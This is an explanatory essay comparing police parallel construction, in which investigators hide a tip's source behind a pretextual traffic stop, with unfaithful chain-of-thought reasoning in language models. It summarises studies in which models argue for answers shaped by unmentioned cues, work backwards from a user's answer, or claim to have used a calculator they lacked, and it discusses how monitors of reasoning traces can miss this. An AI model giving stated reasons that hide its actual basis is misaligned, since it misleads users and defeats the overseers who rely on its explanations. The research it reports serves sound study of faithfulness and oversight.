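# Hidden Reasoning Behind Acceptable Justifications: Language Models and Evidence Laundering in Court

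## Evidence laundering and unfaithful reasoning: the basic ideas

Researchers call a language model's reasoning unfaithful when the model's explanation of an answer does not reflect how it reached that answer. In American criminal procedure, evidence laundering means passing improperly obtained evidence through a second officer or a second step so that a court accepts it. The two subjects have separate literatures, but in both, the person judging a result receives an acceptable reason for it instead of the real one.

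Shiffman and Cooke, reporting for Reuters in 2013, spoke to a former federal agent who had received tips from a secretive unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration. The unit would name a truck stop, a time and a vehicle. The agents then had the state police find an excuse to stop the vehicle, and a drug dog searched it. After the arrest, the agents pretended that the investigation had begun with the traffic stop. The agency's training material called this parallel construction, which means building a second, presentable route to the evidence so that the first need not come out. One former drug agent compared it to laundering money, saying "you work it backwards to make it clean." The term "evidence laundering", in its looser use, covers parallel construction that hides an unlawful source.

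The model's version comes from a 2023 experiment described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers reordered the options of the multiple-choice example questions in a prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both long superseded, often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations argued in detail for the wrong answer on its merits and never mentioned the ordering.

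### What a model writes before it answers

A language model is a program that has learned, from a large body of text, to predict the next fragment of a text from everything before it. It writes by adding each predicted fragment to the text and predicting again. The prompt is the text it starts from, usually a question with some instructions or background.

A chain of thought is text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. If a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, it will typically write that it needs the third side, apply Pythagoras (25 + 144 = 169, so the side is 13 cm), add the three lengths and answer 30 cm. Users can prompt a model to write a chain of thought by asking it to think step by step. Reasoning models write one without being asked because their developers have trained them to, largely by reinforcement learning,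 a method that strengthens whatever behaviour led to rewarded answers.

A model often gives a better answer when it writes out its steps, because each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. The written steps also look like a record of how the model reached its conclusion, and many researchers treat them as one. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods base a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text accurately describes the model's computation.

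How far anyone can check that assumption depends on what they can see. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels of access, running outward from the computation itself:

- **Internal activations:** the numbers that the model computes on the way to each fragment of text. Only someone with access to the model's inner workings can record them, and they need interpretation.
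- **The raw trace:** the chain of thought exactly as the model generated it.
- **The processed trace:** a summary or filtered version that a provider releases in place of the raw text.
- **The user-facing explanation:** the reasons that appear with the final answer or in a report.

Each step outward can lose information. A summary may omit the hedging, backtracking and corrections that would have let a reader judge how firm the conclusion was, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A final explanation may be written to be clear, to comply with the provider's policies or to persuade.

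Readers who can't see a model's thinking text can lose a lot of information. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in questions for 12 open-weight reasoning models. A keyword search found acknowledgement of the hint about 87.5% of the time in the thinking text and about 28.6% in the answer text. Keyword searches are crude, since a trace can repeat the hint's wording without saying that the hint had any effect. A more careful classifier found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. Even so, someone who reads only these models' answers would still have trouble noticing a hint that the raw trace would have revealed.

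### Faithful, plausible, correct, monitorable

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason reflects the process that produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the reason is to the people who read it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, stressed the distinction because many researchers conflated the two. Their example is a judge who receives a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give the judge, because a clumsy one would at least give the judge a reason to question it.

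Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore cannot measure its faithfulness. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who already knew how the model had decided would not need the explanation. An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on, but actually highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

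Barez and colleagues set several conditions for faithful reasoning. Each stated step has to matter, so that replacing it with its negation would change the conclusion. The conclusion has to depend on the stated steps and not on some unstated motive. The account must also be complete, which means it includes every critical cause, though it need not describe every computation. They add soundness, meaning that the reasoning meets normal standards of logic. This condition fits poorly with the others because, as they concede, a model can reason badly, and a faithful account would then show bad reasoning.

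The triangle example shows how faithfulness differs from correctness. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the hypotenuse as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides and gets the correct perimeter, 30. The trace is unfaithful because someone following the written steps would not have reached 30. If the model had used the 16 and answered 33, the answer would have been wrong, but the trace could have been faithful. If the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from, making the answer wrong and the trace unfaithful.

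Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the computation, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that every method would fail a strict yes-or-no test. They call instead for judging whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they measure faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Young cites an example in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

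Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a given behaviour from a model's reasoning and outputs. The observer may be a person or another model, and Li and colleagues require it to beat a simple baseline on cases it has not seen. Monitorability therefore depends on both the behaviour and the observer, and one monitor may be able to use a trace that another cannot.

Li and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-14B look for security flaws in computer code. In one case it wrote that null characters hidden in a string would make the program reserve too little memory for a copy. A jury of three other models, which had the code, the written reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, unanimously accepted the analysis. Human reviewers rejected it because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the copy fits. The jury was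 poor at judging code. Over the whole test it gave 42% of the analyses exactly the right grade, when grading every one "correct" would have scored 53%. There was, however, some evidence that the written reasoning was connected to the model's verdicts. When the researchers neutralised an internal pattern associated with identifying a vulnerability, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random patterns. This modest difference falls well short of proving the written reasoning faithful, but the jury's errors are no reason to call it unfaithful either.

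A monitor can also detect that a cue changed a model's answer when it is unknown whether the model's reasoning trace is faithful. On a history question about Pope Urban II and Jerusalem, DeepSeek-14B correctly chose pilgrimage. When the prompt said a "Stanford professor" thought the passage was about trade routes, the model chose trade routes. A monitor separated swayed from unswayed answers of this kind without error in 22 cases. A rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the trace was hardly necessary. In the cases that Li and colleagues selected for closer study, 73% of the traces mentioned the authority. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model failed, and it remains unknown whether those mentions describe how the cue took effect.

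### What a court has to know

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and requires probable cause for a warrant, which means adequate grounds to believe that somebody has committed or is about to commit an offence. The amendment does not specify a penalty for a breach in a criminal case, so judges created the exclusionary rule, under which US courts generally bar evidence that officials obtained illegally. The Supreme Court has said the rule is meant to deter police from searching unlawfully, since they have less reason to do so if they know they will lose the evidence. Other countries have a weaker rule or none. English courts may exclude such evidence but do not have to, and Indian courts generally admit relevant evidence even if it was stolen.

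A defendant invokes the rule by filing a motion to suppress, usually before trial. At the hearing, the judge hears evidence on how the police obtained the material and decides whether the prosecution may use it. The defendant must show that the search violated their own rights, not someone else's.

The rule would be easy to evade if it covered only what the police seized in the unlawful search. Suppose officers search a home illegally, find the key to a station locker and open the locker. They would not have had the key without the illegal search, so courts treat the locker's contents as "fruit of the poisonous tree" and exclude them too. The legal defect that passes from the search to the contents is called taint. Courts recognise exceptions, for instance where the police had a separate lawful source or would inevitably have found the evidence, and each exception requires the judge to compare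 the unlawful route to the evidence with another route.

None of this works unless the court knows the actual source. Okello Chatrie knew that investigators had found him through a geofence warrant, an order for location data from devices in a given area during a given period. He has fought that warrant since 2019, and Techdirt's *SCOTUS Hands Down Limited 4th Amendment Win In Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reports that he won a partial victory in the Supreme Court. A driver who believes that a trooper happened to notice a traffic violation has no comparable warrant to challenge.

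The driver can challenge only the stop, which may well be lawful. Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side*, a 2018 investigation of parallel construction, explains that under the Supreme Court's decision in *Whren v. United States*, an officer with probable cause to believe that a driver has broken a traffic rule may stop the car whatever the officer's real motive. *Whren* did not decide whether earlier illegality, such as an unlawful wiretap that produced the tip, would taint the evidence found in the stop. The poisonous-tree doctrine addresses that question, but a judge who has heard only about the stop will never reach it. The doctrine then also fails to deter illegality, because the agency that broke the law loses nothing.

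### The shared structure

In both settings, an actual basis causes a result, but the account of that result replaces the actual basis with a stated reason. The reviewer would have acted differently had they known the actual basis.

| | The traffic stop | The multiple-choice answer |
|---|---|---|
| Actual basis | A tip from a secret unit | The position of the right answers in the prompt |
| Result | A search and an arrest | The chosen option |
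| Stated reason | A traffic violation | An argument on the merits |
| Reviewer | The judge, prompted by the defence | The user, or a monitor that reads the trace |
| Likely response to the actual basis | An inquiry into where the tip came from | Discounting or rechecking the answer |

The comparison covers only omissions where the reviewer would have acted differently had they known. A police report leaves out the make of the officer's radio, and a chain of thought leaves out most of the arithmetic inside the model, without misleading anyone. "Acted differently" has to include asking further questions as well as reaching a different ruling, because many hidden tips are lawful. Human Rights Watch counts cases in which the concealed source was an informant or a court-ordered wiretap, and a judge who knew of it might still have admitted the evidence. Concealing the source would nevertheless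 have denied the defence the chance to argue the point and, as Shiffman and Cooke note, to look for signs of entrapment, mistakes or biased witnesses.

The basis matters for somewhat different reasons in the two cases. The drugs were in the truck no matter what led the police to it, and a court that excludes them does so because of how the police behaved. A model's basis for an answer, however, affects whether the answer is right. If a model picks an option because earlier answers had the same letter, its choice is reliable only as long as that pattern lasts.

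Parallel construction and a model's omission may also differ in intent. Human Rights Watch defines parallel construction as a deliberate effort to conceal where evidence came from, and the agent who leaves a tip out of a report knows about the tip. A model may leave out a cause of its answer without knowing about it or intending to conceal it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma-3-27B misread a short function for generating random numbers. In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts. Nobody had planted the original names as a trap, and an explanation that left them out would have omitted the main cause of the mistake without anyone having decided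 to hide it.

Other omissions are harder to classify because the model clearly received the relevant information, and its trace may even mention it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models cues about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and counted how often the trace stated the decision to tailor the answer to them. Mentioning the preference was not enough, just as a police report that mentions a tip but attributes the stop to a broken tail light does not disclose why the stop took place. Every model stated the decision less often when the cue came through a software tool, for example in retrieved emails, than when the same words were in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Because the study measured only whether the trace contained this statement, it cannot distinguish a model that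 conceals its reliance on the cue from one that never put that reliance into words.

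## How investigators conceal the source of evidence

The best-documented form of parallel construction is a traffic stop that local police make at another agency's request. Officers call it a whisper stop, or a wall stop because it walls the larger investigation off from the suspect. Each step may be lawful on its own, but the officers conceal the source of the evidence by omitting facts when they later describe how the case began.

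### From the tip to the courtroom

The tips in the Reuters story came from the Drug Enforcement Administration's Special Operations Division, which dates from 1994. According to Shiffman and Cooke, the division draws on overseas intercepts by the National Security Agency (NSA), informants, foreign police forces, domestic wiretaps, and a database of about a billion records, mostly phone and internet logs. Officers on the road receive very little of this information. Arthur Rizer, a former federal prosecutor who worked in the division from 2010 to 2013, told Human Rights Watch that a tip might consist of only a white car, an intersection and a time. The division typically does not tell officers how it got the information, so an officer may not know the source when a defence lawyer later asks about it.

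The tip comes with an instruction to keep it secret. In a document obtained by Reuters, the division directed agents to leave its involvement out of investigative reports, affidavits, courtroom testimony and even their discussions with prosecutors. The agents were then to use "normal investigative techniques to recreate the information". Requests to local police can be more direct. Human Rights Watch found several lookout notices in leaked emails from a private intelligence firm. In these notices, the sender described a vehicle and told officers to develop their own probable cause for stopping it.

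The officer follows the car until the driver breaks a traffic rule, which usually doesn't take long. Officers have cited speeding, failing to signal a lane change, drifting over a lane line and overly tinted windows. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) quotes Joel Babb, a Texas sheriff's deputy, who testified that under the state's traffic code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for."

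A traffic offence alone justifies stopping a car but not searching it for drugs. The simplest way round this is to ask the driver for consent, which people often give even against their interest. If the driver refuses, the officer can have a drug dog sniff the outside of the car without a warrant, and search the car if the dog reacts. The officer may not prolong the stop to wait for the dog without further grounds for suspicion. Many lower courts have loosened that limit with a doctrine called collective knowledge, which treats what one officer knows as known to the others on the case. A patrol officer who doesn't know why a car matters can then hold it based on what a drug agent knows. Prosecutors have to reveal the agent's involvement to use this argument, which may be one reason wall stops appear in published rulings at all.

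Written reports can also obscure the source. Babb testified that in his reports on whisper stops he typically wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge", a phrase that only readers who can decode it would recognize as a reference to a tip. Prosecutors can be misled too. One told Reuters that a drug agent had attributed a Florida case to an informant. When the prosecutor pressed for details, a supervisor admitted that the tip had come from an NSA intercept by way of the Special Operations Division. The prosecutor lost confidence in the investigation and never filed charges. Most people who handle a case start from the officer's account, and *Laundering Police Lies* (Gershowitz and Lewis, 2023) argues that several doctrines of criminal procedure let police "bake lies into cases at an early stage".

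Investigators can also create a second route to evidence through a subpoena or a consent search. Drug agents who found useful call records through Hemisphere, a programme that gave them access to an enormous store of AT&T data, could subpoena the same records and cite the subpoena. In a New Mexico case, defence lawyers used security video from the Albuquerque bus station to allege that a drug agent had secretly searched luggage during a layover. The agent then waited for the passengers to return and asked the defendant for permission to search his bag. If the allegation was right, the consent search concealed an earlier, illegal search.

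### How the practice came to light

The Reuters reporters had undated internal documents and had interviewed a dozen current or former federal agents, who confirmed that they had used parallel construction. Most of the agents defended it, as did two senior officials who spoke for the drug agency on condition of anonymity, so no one seriously disputed that the practice existed. Two days later, *IRS manual detailed DEA's use of hidden intel evidence* (Shiffman and Ingram, 2013) reported that a manual for agents of the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, had included similar instructions for two years.

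emptywheel's *About the Reuters DEA Special Operations Division Story* objected that the practice was "not new in the least". The division was no secret, since it appeared in the drug agency's budget documents, but those documents did not mention how agents accounted for its tips in court.

After reading the Reuters story, the journalist CJ Ciaramella obtained the agency's training material through a Freedom of Information Act request, *DEA policies on "parallel construction"*. Human Rights Watch studied the documents. One set of training notes contrasts soldiers and spies, who never have to prove anything to the public, with drug agents, who have to take their evidence before a jury but must also protect the sources and methods behind their information. According to a 2007 presentation, parallel construction "can shield information that might otherwise be discoverable", meaning information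 that the defence might have a right to obtain. This statement is stronger evidence of purpose than any agent's recollection, because the agency wrote it for its own staff.

Human Rights Watch's investigation ran from April 2016 to October 2017. Its researchers read records from 95 federal and state cases and interviewed 24 people, including defence lawyers and current and former officials. They found that the FBI, the immigration service and the federal firearms bureau had requested pretextual stops, as had the drug agency. The earliest published rulings that seemed to describe such stops concerned events in Indiana and Illinois in 1985. As early as 1976, a committee of intelligence officials worried that defendants' requests for evidence would expose surveillance methods, and a 1983 document proposed helping drug agencies develop evidence independently to "build a firebreak" in the trail.

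### Why nobody can give a rate

Officials give different accounts of how often this happens. Robert Litt, a former general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence, was confident that it occurs in only a small minority of criminal cases. One of the senior drug officials said agents used it every day, and Rizer called the use of the division's tips in prosecutions "a daily affair". These statements can all be true, because a technique can be used every day somewhere in the country but in only a small share of all cases. None of the statements is based on a count, and a drug agency official told Reuters that the agency does not track what happens to tips after the division sends them out.

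Outsiders cannot count the cases either. The 95 known cases came from defence lawyers, press coverage, the American Civil Liberties Union and searches of legal databases, partly for terms such as "wall stop". They show that the practice exists and how it works, but they cannot be used to estimate how common it is, and they include no cases in which the concealment held. Some surfaced by luck. In one New Mexico trial, it emerged that an officer had mentioned a "whisper stop from DEA" to a dispatcher without realising that a recording was running. A man convicted in Arizona learned the truth about his stop only afterwards, when records came out in a federal court in California.

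Most drug defendants plead guilty before trial and never ask to see the evidence. Agents told Reuters that prosecutors sometimes dropped charges when a trial might have exposed the division. Stops that turn up nothing rarely reach a criminal court. After one fruitless search, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". If this deputy's offhand estimate is even roughly right, court records omit most of the people police stop this way.

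### What *Whren* permits and what it left open

*Whren v. United States* (1996) began when plainclothes drug officers in Washington, D.C., stopped a truck for traffic offences and saw bags of crack cocaine in a passenger's hands. The defendants argued that drivers break minor traffic rules so often that police could use them as an excuse to stop almost anyone. They asked the Supreme Court to consider whether a reasonable officer would have made the stop for the reason given. The Court unanimously refused, holding that probable cause for the traffic violation was enough to justify the stop.

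Human Rights Watch quotes a hearing in a Georgia case where a defence lawyer got a state trooper to agree that he had made a whisper stop, had known exactly what he was looking for, and had pretended otherwise to protect an informant. The judge confirmed this with the trooper, then told the lawyer that the pretext made no difference under Supreme Court law and asked him to move on.

Lower courts have gone further. One upheld a search for drugs by an officer who knew that the government had already replaced the drugs with a sham substance. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld a stop in which the driver had committed no traffic violation and the officers had falsely said they saw one. Judge Marsha Berzon agreed that precedent required this result, but wrote that such precedents "enable artifice and abuse by law enforcement", with a disproportionate effect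 on racial minorities.

The *Whren* officers came across the truck while on patrol, so the Court had no reason to consider whether an earlier illegal search would taint such a stop. A defence lawyer who suspects such a search would naturally ask the officer why he really stopped the car. A judge applying *Whren* may treat that as a question about motive and disallow it as irrelevant, in which case the lawyer doesn't learn the source of the officer's information.

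### A staged crash and an unanswered request

In *United States v. Alverez-Tejeda*, drug agents hid the source of their evidence in an unusually elaborate way, by staging a crash and a car theft. The Intercept's *Welcome to Law Enforcement's "Dark Side"* recounts that in 2004 the agents learned from intercepted phone calls and their own surveillance that Ascension Alverez-Tejeda was driving drugs from Los Angeles to Washington state. They wanted to search the car without revealing the phone calls. As he and his girlfriend pulled away from a traffic light, the car in front stopped short. He braked in time, but a truck hit him from behind. Police arrested the truck driver for drunken driving and asked the couple to move their car to a parking lot, leave the keys in it and sit in the police cruiser. Someone posing as a thief then drove the car away. The police recovered it, obtained a search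 warrant and found cocaine and methamphetamine.

The driver in front, the drunk and the thief were all drug agents or local police officers. A federal trial judge ruled that the hoax had violated the Fourth Amendment. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling, calling the agents' treatment of Alverez-Tejeda "relatively mild".

The appeals court's decision gives defenders of parallel construction only limited support, because the trick it approved was played on a suspect, and the court knew about the surveillance and the staging when it ruled.

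In *United States v. Lara*, a federal drug prosecution in northern California, the defence suspected a hidden source but could not prove there was one. In 2013 the defendant's lawyers asked for the subpoenas that the drug agency had issued for phone data, because they suspected it had collected more than it admitted or was hiding other surveillance. Judge Elizabeth Laporte said she was "very disturbed" by reports that agents obtained information one way, replicated it another way and never told the court. She also said, "I have to say that I wonder," but she let the prosecution withhold the subpoenas because the defence had not shown that agents had done this in Lara's case.

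### Laundering through a second officer

*Unknown Unknowns* (2018), a webinar on parallel construction by the national defence lawyers' association (NACDL), used "evidence laundering" in its looser sense. *Evidence Laundering in a Post-Herring World* (Levine, Turner and Wright, 2016) uses the stricter sense, in which one officer obtains evidence through a constitutional mistake and a second officer develops it. The original taint "disappears in the wash" because the court admits the evidence on the basis of the second officer's good faith.

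The decision in their title, *Herring v. United States* (2009), arose in Alabama. An officer who wanted to arrest Bennie Dean Herring asked a clerk to check for outstanding warrants, and a neighbouring county's database showed one. The officer arrested Herring, searched him and his truck, and found methamphetamine and a gun he could not legally own. But nobody had updated the database, and minutes later the clerk called back to say that the warrant was no longer valid.

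Courts had long admitted some evidence that police obtained by reasonably relying on someone else's mistake, such as a judge's error in issuing a warrant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Herring v. United States*, the case was the first in which the Supreme Court applied this good-faith exception to a police error about a warrant. The Court held that judges should exclude evidence only when police misconduct is deliberate enough for exclusion to deter it and culpable enough to justify losing the evidence. Reckless, grossly negligent, or repeatedly careless conduct can meet that standard, but one county's isolated bookkeeping error in this case did not.

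Levine and colleagues object to how courts have since applied this reasoning. Courts have admitted evidence after faulty judgments and failures of communication within police teams, as well as after database errors. They typically examine one officer's conduct or a single incident, even though modern policing depends on teamwork and delegation. The collective knowledge doctrine strengthens the objection, because courts can pool officers' knowledge under it but judge their mistakes individually. For example, a patrol officer can rely on a drug agent's suspicion to justify holding a car. If the agent made a constitutional mistake in forming that suspicion, the patrol officer's innocence may still keep the evidence admissible.

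Laundering in this narrower sense doesn't require anyone to lie, since the judge in *Herring* knew how the police had obtained the evidence. The Court also said that exclusion is meant for deliberate violations, so an agency that deliberately breaks the law gets little protection from the decision and has to rely on the court never finding out.

### The officials' defence

Officials mainly argue that disclosure would ruin sources they need. Naming an informant may put that person in danger, and traffickers who learn how an intercept works can avoid it. The Supreme Court accepted in *Roviaro v. United States* (1957) that the government may sometimes withhold an informant's identity from a defendant, and Litt cited that case to Human Rights Watch. Several agents also told Reuters that the tips had led to the capture of smugglers who might otherwise have escaped, though one estimated that only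 60% of the tips were accurate.

They also argue that the second route is itself lawful, because the driver really was speeding and the dog really did react. Litt argues that defendants may challenge evidence that derives from unlawful activity, but generally have no right to challenge government activity that did not lead to the evidence. Waqar Hasib, the prosecutor in *Lara*, made the same argument in court. He agreed that giving a judge a false account of a source in an affidavit would be a problem, but said that using one technique to re-create what another had found was "an entirely different scenario". Laporte asked about a legal search that agents made only because of what they had learned from an earlier illegal one. Hasib replied that the exception for a separate lawful source, the independent source doctrine, covered it, and that he had no concern about it.

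Laporte thought her example might well be fruit of the poisonous tree. A judge could have settled the disagreement on the facts of a particular case, but parallel construction keeps those facts from the judge. Human Rights Watch therefore objects that the government "secretly places itself in the judge's role". Even if Litt's principle is sound, the agency that wants to use the evidence decides whether the hidden activity led to it, without hearing from the other side.

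The need for secrecy does not answer this objection, because judges already have procedures for examining an informant's identity or classified evidence in private, as Lawrence Lustberg, a New Jersey defence lawyer, pointed out to Reuters. An agency can protect a source from the public, and even from the defendant, without hiding it from the court. That the technique is "decades old, a bedrock concept", as one drug official put it, is also a weak defence, because investigators who hide the details of a practice from judges can use it for decades without a judge ever approving it.

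Rizer offered a different defence, saying that the division took pains to break no laws and that the public should worry about how much surveillance those laws allow. He may be right about the division's conduct. But he and Litt had inside knowledge that a defendant lacks, and a defendant cannot test their assurances in court.

### Licence-plate readers in 2025 and 2026

Recent examples mostly involve automated licence-plate readers, roadside cameras that record when and where each car passes. Tau and Burke, reporting for the Associated Press in November 2025, found that the US Border Patrol runs these records through an algorithm that flags unusual journeys. Agents then ask local police to stop the drivers. Former officials said the agency had tried for years to keep the programme out of police reports and court documents, and had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing it.

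In February 2025 a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a delivery driver, for doing 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. The Border Patrol had requested the stop. Officers found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him. The employer estimated it spent $20,000 on lawyers.

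Babb found nothing when he searched the car of Alek Schott, a Houston man who had driven to a town near the border in 2022, stayed overnight and gone to a business meeting. Deputies held him for more than an hour. Schott, who was innocent, brought a civil case, through which his lawyers recovered messages from a group chat that Babb had deleted from his phone. Federal agents and local deputies had used the chat to trade tips about drivers.

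Nobody outside the agency knows how well the flags work. One former agent claimed he found contraband 85% of the time once he learned which patterns to look for, but a former official elsewhere knew of no successful seizure based on travel patterns alone. The agency told the reporters that strict policies and constitutional protections govern its use of the cameras, and declined to give operational details, citing national security. Its methods have continued to spread. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists a September 2026 report that the government also analyses Americans' finances to choose drivers for traffic stops.

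Some local police have written policies that tell officers to conceal their use of automated license plate readers (ALPRs). 404 Media's *‘DO NOT MENTION ALPR USAGE’* describes a policy in Wapello County, Iowa, that forbids officers to mention the readers to people they stop, or in a report or complaint "unless absolutely necessary". *Cops Play Hide and Seek About Using Spy Tech to Avoid Scrutiny* (Gullo and Schwartz, 2026) reports that departments are telling officers not to mention the readers during stops and are also concealing their use from people who request public records. 404 Media also found that police had been advised to be as vague as permissible about why they had looked up a plate, so the search logs may reveal little.

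Courts have only begun to consider whether such searches are legal. Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports on a deputy who began following a rental car only because it had California plates. The judge found the deputy's warrantless search of plate-reader data unconstitutional and suppressed the evidence. R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) calls this the first ruling in the country that a search of the network run by Flock, a large supplier of the cameras, had violated someone's Fourth Amendment rights. The judge could rule on the search because the court knew about it, but under a rule like Wapello County's, the deputy's report might never have mentioned it.

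## How a language model comes to state reasons it did not use

A language model may state a reason it did not use because it settled on an answer before writing any reasoning, worked backwards from an answer in the prompt, fixed a mistake without saying so, or responded to something it never mentions. A careful reader of the reasoning trace can detect only some of these.

### Answers settled before the reasoning

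Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning may not have caused the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) defines post-hoc reasoning as reasoning that a model generates after the conclusion is established. To test for it, the researchers cut chains of thought short after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. If further sentences did not change the answer, they probably did not determine it.

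Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the settled answer inside the model. They gave five small models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and recorded each model's activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last point before the reasoning begins. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it went on to answer "no". They then scored each new question by how closely its activations aligned with the resulting direction, w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

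The score often predicted the answer the model gave after reasoning. Cox and colleagues measured this by the chance that a random "yes" case scores above a random "no" case, which is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. This chance was at least 0.98 for every model on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Writing out the reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, compared with 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. The models seem to have worked out many of the logic answers as they wrote, but to have had the anachronism answers from the start.

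To test whether the direction affected the answer, the researchers added a multiple of w to the activations while the model was writing. This flipped correct answers to wrong ones more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. It also changed the reasoning. One model, pushed towards "yes" on a sports question, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and argued from that premise. In other cases the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. A reader can catch the faulty inference by checking the logic, but must know which sport Messi plays to catch the false premise.

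This experiment shows how a small model argues for an answer that has already been fixed, in this case by the researchers. Unrelated pushes also flipped up to about half of the answers, as one would expect from a model reduced to guessing. When Cox and colleagues tried a reasoning model, neither kind of push flipped many answers, so the result may not apply to the models people now use most.

An early answer isn't necessarily final either. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The models had not needed their own reasoning to answer questions about anachronisms. But when the researchers replaced it with reasoning that contained a planted mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers to those questions.

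Post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. A model may recognise an anachronism at once and then write down the fact that revealed it, just as a police officer can write an accurate report after a stop. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought when their initial belief was strong, and that unfaithful reasoning was more likely when that belief was weak. A test that treats reasoning as unfaithful whenever the model gives the same answer without it would therefore flag many of the wrong cases.

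### Reasoning worked backwards from an answer

The clearest view of backwards reasoning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), published on the Transformer Circuits Thread of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular words. They broke the model's activity into features, internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts such as "5" or "divide by 5". They then drew attribution graphs, diagrams that show which features contributed to other features and to the next word.

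In two of the researchers' examples, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation in their graph of the model's internal steps. They call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for whether it is true. They could not rule out that their method had missed a calculation.

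In the other example, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, then multiplied it by 5 to get 4. A reader would assume that the model had tried to compute the cosine and derived 4 from the result. The attribution graph showed that the model instead worked backward from the user's answer to get 0.8, without disclosing this in its text. Features for the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 combined to activate a feature for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which led the model to write 0.8.

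Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by intervening in the model. When they suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model's response moved away from 0.8. When they changed the answer the user suggested, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new one. For comparison, they used a problem the model could do, which required the square root of 0.64. The model always took the square root of 64, got 8 and ended with the correct answer whatever the user suggested, despite some second-guessing.

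In parallel construction, an agent who already has the drugs works backwards to find a lawful stop that leads to them, just as the model worked backwards from a 4 to a number that led to it.

The researchers chose these prompts expecting a particular result, and they call the example somewhat artificial. Their method also could not explain why the model used the user's answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that the technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needs several hours to interpret the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. The cosine example therefore shows that a model can work backwards from an answer while presenting its steps as if they led to it, but not how often this happens.

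### Silent corrections and unmentioned shortcuts

Sometimes a model makes a mistake in its written reasoning and then continues as if it had not, like the model that computed a hypotenuse of 16 and added 13. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. For n = 1 it gave a = 3, b = 3, c = 2, which doesn't work. It then checked the equation using b = 2 and c = 3, which works.

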